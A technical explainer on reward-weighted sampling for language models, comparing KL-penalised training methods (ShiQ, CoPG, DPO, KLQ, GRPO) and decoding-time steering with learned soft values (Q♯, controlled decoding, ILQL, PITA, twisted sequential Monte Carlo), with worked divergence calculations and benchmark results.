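Higher reward alone doesn't show that a model samples in proportion to exponentiated reward. Because J(π) = −β KL(π‖π*) + β log Z, a policy's shortfall from the best possible penalised score measures its divergence from the target distribution π*. Calculating the shortfall requires Z, which is available only in small problems.

Clavier and colleagues tested ShiQ and CoPG on a problem in which a policy chooses among three options with rewards of 2.5, 2 and 1. The reference policy is uniform and β is 0.5, so the target probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The training data came from two sampling distributions that favored the worst option. One gave the best option a probability of 10% and the worst 70%, and the other gave them 5% and 90%. Both methods still converged to the target without importance weights, ShiQ slightly faster.

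DPO converged to a different policy. The simulated preferences always favoured the option with the higher reward, while DPO assumes that people sometimes prefer the worse one, less often as the gap in reward grows. With perfectly consistent preferences, DPO's loss keeps falling as the best option's probability approaches 1. If that probability reached 1, the penalised score would be 0.17 below the optimum. The test confirms that ShiQ's loss has the right solution when every option appears in the data, but it only involved choosing one of three options, so it didn't test anything specific to long texts.

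Z is unknown for real language models, but it is the same for every policy trained on the same prompts with the same reward, reference model and β. The difference between two policies' penalised scores, divided by β, therefore gives the difference in their divergences from the target. Clavier and colleagues plot reward against divergence from the reference model, which provides the quantities needed to compare methods at a fixed β. However, they tuned the temperature β separately to get each method's best result, and so compared policies with different targets.

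By the same reasoning, KLQ and PPO were about equally far from the target distribution in Brown and colleagues' experiments, since their penalised scores were similar. KLQ's higher win rate doesn't mean it sampled from that distribution more accurately.

In the mathematics experiments, the benchmark scores give a rough estimate of how close training came to the target distribution. With β at 0.002, a model that matched the target would solve a problem practically every time if the original model solves it even once in a million attempts. The best 7-billion-parameter model trained by Yuan and colleagues solved AIME24 problems in 30.5% of attempts.

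Each percentage point of wrong answers adds nearly 5 to the divergence, because a wrong answer earns 1 less reward than a correct one and the identity divides that difference by 0.002. The trained model's average divergence from the target on AIME24 is therefore above 330, if the original model has at least a one-in-a-million chance of solving each problem. The original model's divergence is at most 447, so training removed at most about a quarter of it. The AIME24 problems tested generalisation, and the divergence may be lower on the training problems. GRPO's model is almost as far from the same target.

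At this temperature, nearly all of the measured distance comes from wrong answers, so accuracy is a good proxy for it. But accuracy doesn't show whether the model keeps the reference model's variety among correct answers. Losing all but one of a hundred equally likely correct solutions lowers the penalised score by only about 0.009, less than the effect of one percentage point of accuracy. A simple check would be to sample several correct responses to one problem and compare their log-ratios, which are equal for an exact sampler when the rewards are equal. This check requires neither Z nor a learned value.

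## Steering a frozen model with learned soft values

All the methods so far put the soft values into the language model's weights. A developer can instead leave the model frozen and apply the Boltzmann policy during generation. For each candidate token, the sampler adds Q(s,a)/β to the reference model's log-probability, then normalises, which cancels V(s) because it is the same for every candidate. A second, usually much smaller network supplies the Q-values. This method requires the large model's next-token probabilities, but no gradients through it.

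### A training target that stays fixed

The second network could learn by bootstrapping, with all the instability that brings, but text generation allows something simpler. When the reward comes only at the end, substituting the soft Bellman equation into itself removes every intermediate value and leaves the formula derived earlier,

V(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s].

Q(s,a) is the same average over completions that start with a. The right-hand side does not depend on the learner's current estimates, and the labels come from a frozen model's completions, so learning the values is ordinary supervised learning. A PPO critic, by contrast, predicts how well the current policy will do, so its target shifts with every update. The formula holds only when next states are deterministic.

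### Q♯ and the chance of success

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, train a network to predict the whole distribution of the final reward if the reference model finishes the text. For right-or-wrong rewards, one number describes this distribution: p(s,a), the chance that the reference model answers correctly after token a. The network learns it with cross-entropy, like any yes-or-no classifier, and steering makes the probability of a proportional to

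π_ref(a|s) [1 − p(s,a) + p(s,a) exp(1/β)].

For graded rewards, the network predicts a histogram of the reward, and the bracket becomes the average of exp(R/β) over its bins. The network doesn't depend on the temperature β, so a user can change β without retraining.

The labels must come from the reference model's completions, but steering leads to unfinished texts that the reference model seldom writes. So in every round after the first, the steered model writes up to a random position and the reference model finishes the text. The network trains on every unfinished text after the switch, using the final reward as the label, and on the data from earlier rounds. The first round uses the reference model alone.

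Zhou and colleagues collected 16 solutions per question and stopped after two rounds, when accuracy levelled off. On validation questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the second round raised accuracy from 82.3% to 83.5%. Training on only one unfinished text per response lowered first-round accuracy to 80.5%. Replacing cross-entropy with squared error lowered accuracy by 0.9 points on GSM8K and 2 points on MATH, a set of competition problems.

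They also prove that the average shortfall in the penalised objective shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds. For right-or-wrong rewards, the total shortfall is at most, up to constants,

N [√(L Σ E[(1 − p)/p]) + L max(1/p)],

where N is the size of the vocabulary, the sum runs over all positions and rounds, and L measures the complexity of the network. The proof assumes only that the network can represent the correct success probabilities, whereas proofs for bootstrapping usually need more.

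This form of the bound has no factor of exp(1/β), which Zhou and colleagues present as an advantage. But the maximum of 1/p is taken over every unfinished text the reference model can write, so it is infinite if any of them already contains a wrong final answer. Their more general bound still holds in that case, but it has a factor of up to exp(1/β), or about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Both bounds also include the vocabulary size as a factor, so neither can predict how much data a real run needs.

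### Adding the average reward instead

*Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (2023) and value-augmented sampling (Han and colleagues, 2024) also steer a frozen model. Both add the average reward of the reference model's completions, divided by β, to each token's log-probability, and fit this average with a squared error. With right-or-wrong rewards, the average is p, so both methods learn the same number as Q♯ but weight each token by a different formula, exp(p/β).

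Steering by the average barely distinguishes between small chances of success and exaggerates the differences between large ones. At β = 0.1, raising the chance of success p from 0.001 to 0.01 should multiply a token's weight by 9.6, but exp(p/β) rises by only 9%. Raising p from 0.5 to 1 should double the weight, but exp(p/β) grows 148-fold.

Multiplying the token probabilities shows which distribution this samples. Write V̄(s) for the average reward after s, and let

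g(s) = β log Σ_a π_ref(a|s) exp(V̄(s')/β) − V̄(s).

This gap is zero if every next token leads to the same average reward, and positive otherwise. The intermediate averages cancel, as soft values do, but the gaps remain:

π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp((R(x,y) − Σ_t g(s_t))/β).

The result is an exact sampler for a different reward, which subtracts a penalty at every point in a text where the choice of next token could have changed the expected reward. In the two-token example, the penalty is 0 after a and 0.413 after b, which is why a softmax over average rewards gave ba a probability of 0.348 instead of 0.4375.

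Zhou and colleagues give an example with two branches. The left branch always earns a reward of 0.1. In the right branch, the reference model earns a reward of 1 with probability 5% and nothing otherwise. As β approaches zero, steering by the average reward always goes left, because 0.1 is more than 0.05, while steering by soft values leads to the reward of 1. At β = 0.1, if the reference model is equally likely to take either branch, steering by the average goes right 38% of the time and steering by soft values does so 99.8% of the time. The average is the expected reward if the reference model finishes without steering, but steering continues after the branch and would find the rare success.

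They add that the average also causes a larger divergence from the reference model if the left branch is rare. Their figure for Q♯ omits the log 20, or about 3, added by choosing the rare path within the right branch. As β approaches zero, the claim therefore holds only if the left branch is more than 20 times rarer than the right. More generally, the policy defined by exact soft values maximises the penalised objective, so no other policy with the same divergence can earn more reward.

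### The offline forerunner

Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL; Snell et al., 2022) steers language models with values learned entirely from stored text. During generation, it adds a multiple of Q − V to the log-probabilities of a model trained to imitate that text.

ILQL learns by bootstrapping, and taking a maximum over next tokens would select overrated tokens that never appear in the data. It avoids this by fitting V with *expectile regression*, which weights squared errors by τ for underestimates and 1 − τ for overestimates. At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the next tokens in the data, which amounts to steering by the average reward. As τ approaches 1, V approaches the best value among those tokens, as in ordinary Q-learning.

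The soft value also lies between the average and the best case, but no single τ reproduces it. At β = 0.1, an unfinished text with a 20% chance of success would need a τ of about 0.955, and one with a 1% chance would need about 0.991. ILQL can get high reward from a fixed dataset, but its samples therefore do not follow the reward-weighted distribution.

### Results in mathematics

Zhou and colleagues used a one-billion-parameter network to steer eight-billion-parameter Llama models. Their baseline added the average reward, as controlled decoding does. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with one sampled answer and the divergence from the reference model.

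| Benchmark and frozen model | Unsteered | Average reward | Q♯ | Divergence, average reward | Divergence, Q♯ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama 3 | 69.1 | 77.8 | 78.4 | 6.39 | 2.65 |
| GSM8K, Llama 3.1 | 82.9 | 84.5 | 85.1 | 7.43 | 3.67 |
| MATH, Llama 3 | 25.4 | 24.9 | 27.1 | 15.27 | 7.14 |
| MATH, Llama 3.1 | 43.9 | 45.3 | 46.7 | 26.8 | 8.69 |

Q♯'s accuracy is 0.6 to 2.2 points higher than the baseline's. Each score has a standard error of about 1 point on GSM8K and 2 on MATH, so accuracy alone isn't enough to determine which method is better. The difference in divergence is much clearer, with Q♯'s a third to a half of the baseline's.

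A small network can also steer a far larger model. A network with one billion parameters raised Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy on MATH from 60.6% to 63.1%, and one with three billion raised it to 64.1%. Llama 3 70B gained only about one percentage point, and the accuracy of majority votes over eight answers fell slightly.

### Learning from preferences

Many tasks have no reward function, only people's choices between two answers. PITA, by Bobbili and colleagues, learns soft values from such comparisons. Under the logistic model of preferences that DPO uses, the log-odds that answer y beats a fixed answer y₀ equal R(y) − R(y₀). If P is the probability that a completion beats y₀, then

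Q(s,a) = R(y₀) + β log E_ref[(P/(1 − P))^(1/β) | s,a].

For each unfinished text, y₀ is the completion the reference model generates by always taking its most probable token, so R(y₀) is the same for every candidate token and cancels. The data is collected as in Q♯, with the outcome of a comparison as the label.

The implementation departs from this formula because the network predicts the average of P over completions, and PITA uses the odds of that average. Suppose half of the completions after a token beat y₀ with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The average is 0.5, so its odds are 1, but at β = 1 the formula gives the average of 9 and 1/9, which is 4.56. At β = 0.1 the formula gives more than a billion. PITA therefore makes the same kind of error as steering by the average reward.

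Bobbili and colleagues prove an error bound that shrinks roughly as √(d/n), for n comparisons and a reward that is linear in d known features. The bound doesn't cover the shortcut. It also compares the best soft values under the true and estimated rewards, rather than measuring the steered model's true score.

With Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, PITA solved 77.1% of problems, close to Q♯'s 78.4%. A two-stage alternative first fits a reward model to the comparisons and then runs Q♯ on it. It solved 67.2%, fewer than the unsteered model. With a single round of data collection, PITA solved 74.8% and the two-stage method solved 49.9%.

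These comparisons were unusually informative, however, because a correct answer automatically beat a wrong one, which gave PITA much of the information in Q♯'s labels. Another language model ranked only the pairs in which both answers were right or both were wrong. In a test on film reviews, where a classifier's sentiment scores determined every comparison, PITA raised the average score from −0.52 to 0.01 on a scale of roughly −3 to 3. Q♯, with direct access to the scores, reached 0.22.

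PITA's divergence on GSM8K was 6.15, compared with 2.65 for Q♯. Bobbili and colleagues attribute the higher divergence to the model that judged the pairs, but the shortcut may also have contributed. If PITA also ran at β = 0.1, raising the average P from 0.5 to 0.6 multiplied a token's weight by 58, while the same rise in p multiplies it by 1.2 in Q♯.

### A puzzle that weight training failed to solve

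Both groups also tested a puzzle in which several paths lead out from a central point, and the model has to write the path to a given goal. A GPT-2 model trained on solved puzzles learned the shortcut of picking a first step at random and following that path to its end. With five paths, it was right about a fifth of the time.

| Method | Accuracy with five paths (%) |
|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 19.8 |
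| REINFORCE (a basic policy gradient) | 13.1 |
| DPO | 0.0 |
| Q♯ | 97.0 |
| Steering by average reward | 98.6 |
| PITA | 99.7 |

Only the first step is a real choice here, so ranking the options by average reward works as well as ranking them by soft value. Starting from a 20% success rate, the reward-weighted distribution at β = 0.1 is correct more than 99.9% of the time, so the optimum for a policy gradient with a KL penalty is also almost perfect. REINFORCE didn't reach that optimum, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that the shortcut is hard to train out of transformers. A separate classifier avoids that problem because it only has to learn which paths are wrong.

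### When successes are too rare

Soft values estimated from sampled completions are unreliable when successes are rare, as are estimates of Z from a small group. Suppose the reference model succeeds from some unfinished text once in 1,000 attempts. At β = 0.1, the text's soft value is 0.31. A developer who samples 100 completions will see no successes 90% of the time and estimate the value as 0. If exactly one completion succeeds, the estimate is 0.54. If a candidate next token leads to this text, the token's weight should be 23, but the two estimates make it 1 or 221.

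Estimating the weight to within about 10% takes roughly 100/p completions, or 100,000 in this case, because the relative variance of the estimate is close to (1 − p)/p divided by the number of completions. The same ratio appears in the guarantee for Q♯. A weight based on the average reward, exp(p/β), is far less sensitive to errors in p. Estimating p as 0 instead of 0.001 changes it by 1%, but only because such small probabilities barely affect it.

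A trained network can combine evidence from similar texts if some of them succeed. Q♯'s training set excludes every question whose 16 solutions are all right or all wrong. A question with a 1% success rate stays in the data about 15% of the time, and when it does, an average of 6.7% of its solutions are right. Losing most of the hardest questions is probably worse than this exaggeration, which may do little harm because a factor shared by all the candidate tokens mostly cancels.

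The same difficulty affects *process reward models*, which score the individual steps of a solution. Yang and colleagues describe methods that label each step automatically by sampling completions from it. They cite a study that found these labels were often worse than human ones.

### Correcting the values during generation

Steering one text at a time offers no way to recover from a wrong value. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, generate K texts in parallel and correct for wrong values along the way. *Sequential Monte Carlo* extends each unfinished text by one token, gives each a weight, and then draws K texts from the current ones in proportion to their weights, so texts with high weights tend to be copied and those with low weights tend to be dropped.

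The "twist" is a learned function ψ(s) that anticipates the final reward. The ideal twist is exp(V(s)/β). If the tokens come from the steered policy, the weight of an unfinished text s is

w(s) = Σ_a π_ref(a|s) ψ(s') / ψ(s),

where s' is s with token a added. The numerator is the exponentiated soft value computed from the next candidates, and the denominator is the earlier estimate of the same quantity. If the learned values satisfy the soft Bellman equation, every weight is 1. If the network underrated s, the weight is above 1 and s gets extra copies. At the last token, the true exp(R/β) enters the weight, so the samples approach the reward-weighted distribution as K grows, even with poor twists.

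In the two-token example, suppose the twists come from average rewards. Steering alone then picks b as the first letter 39.8% of the time instead of 50%. At the next step, a text that starts with a has a weight of 1, and one that starts with b has 4/2.65, or 1.51. With two parallel texts, resampling raises the share of b to 44.7%, and the share approaches 50% as the number of texts grows.

When K is small, the K texts may all miss a certain kind of answer, and the sampler can't recover it later. Zhao and colleagues therefore train the twists to minimise the divergence of the target from the twisted distribution at every length, which heavily penalises underrating a good beginning. Each update raises log ψ on beginnings of texts from the target and lowers it on beginnings from the current approximation. The target texts come from rejection sampling where that is practical, and otherwise from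 the weighted samples. They also list alternative losses, including the squared soft Bellman residual.

### Measuring the distance from the target

The weights also provide an estimate of Z, which is missing from most of the experiments on training the model's weights. Averaging the weights over the K texts at each step and multiplying the averages across steps gives an unbiased estimate of Z. The logarithm of this estimate is, on average, a lower bound on log Z.

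Zhao and colleagues add an upper bound that requires one exact sample from the target. They place this sample among the K texts and protect it from deletion, which makes the average of the same logarithm too high. Exact samples are easy to get when the target is the reference model's distribution conditional on some label, such as a star rating. The reference model generates a text, a rating is drawn for it from the classifier, and the text is treated as an exact sample for that rating.

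The simplest version uses K completions from the reference model, with no twists or resampling. For a prompt with a success rate of 0.001 at β = 0.1, log Z is 3.14. With K = 100, the lower and upper bounds on log Z average 0.52 and 5.25. With K = 10,000, they average about 3.09 and 3.18. The gap between the bounds is an upper limit on the sum of the two divergences between the sampler's output and the target, so a wide gap is a sign that the output may be far from the target. The lower estimate alone doesn't provide this warning, because most runs with K = 100 return exactly 0.

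Once log Z is known, the penalised score of any model π gives KL(π‖π*), by the identity used earlier. Exact samples from the target also give the divergence in the other direction:

KL(π*‖π) = E_π*[R/β − log(π/π_ref)] − log Z.

Policy-gradient training with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π*), which can stay small even when the model almost stops producing one kind of good answer. Suppose the target π* is split evenly between two kinds of answer, and the model π produces one of them only once in a million samples. KL(π‖π*) is then 0.69, while KL(π*‖π) is 6.2. Zhao and colleagues recommend KL(π*‖π) for detecting this problem in models trained with PPO.

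Penalised scores rank policies by their distance from the same target. By this measure, Q♯ is closer to the target than steering by the average reward, but the unsteered model is closer than either. On GSM8K with Llama 3 8B, Q♯'s score at β = 0.1 is 0.784 minus 0.1 × 2.65, or 0.519. Steering by the average reward scores 0.139, which puts it 3.8 further from the target than Q♯, and the unsteered model scores 0.691. The order is the same in all four rows of the table of mathematics results.

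An exact sampler can't score below the reference model, so the learned values must contain substantial errors. The calculation is approximate because the tests lowered the sampling temperature to 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens. It is also based on taking the reported divergences as totals for a whole response. If they were averages per token, the steered models would score even lower.

### The cost of each generated token

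Q♯'s network takes the text and one candidate token as input and returns one value, so a naive program would run it once for every token in the vocabulary. Zhou and colleagues evaluate only the reference model's 20 most likely candidates, in a single pass in which the candidates can't affect one another. A network that returns values for the whole vocabulary at once was about a point less accurate on both benchmarks.

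| Method | Value added at each token | Distribution of the samples | Passes per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled decoding, value-augmented sampling | average reward | exact for an altered reward | one by the frozen model, one by the value network |
| ILQL | between average and best-case value | imitation model reweighted by ordinary Q-values | one by the imitation model, one by the value network |
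| Q♯ | soft value | reward-weighted, if the values are exact | one by the frozen model, one by a small network for 20 candidates |
| PITA | log-odds of the average preference | approximate even with perfect training | as for Q♯ |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | soft value, corrected by weights | reward-weighted as K grows | K by each network, plus K reward evaluations at the end |

The small network increases the number of parameters in use by about an eighth with an 8-billion-parameter model, and by less than 2% with a 70-billion-parameter one. It has to run for every token, whereas a model with retrained weights needs no more computation than the original.

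Spending more computation on unsteered samples can improve accuracy more than steering a single answer. On GSM8K, a majority vote over eight unsteered answers from Llama 3 8B was right 85.8% of the time without any value network, compared with 78.4% for one steered answer. Using Q♯'s value network to pick the best of the eight gave 85.9%, and weighting the votes by its scores gave 88.5%. The same weighted vote over eight steered answers gave 89.2%. Voting requires final answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for proofs or conversation, where steering and best-of-n can still be used.
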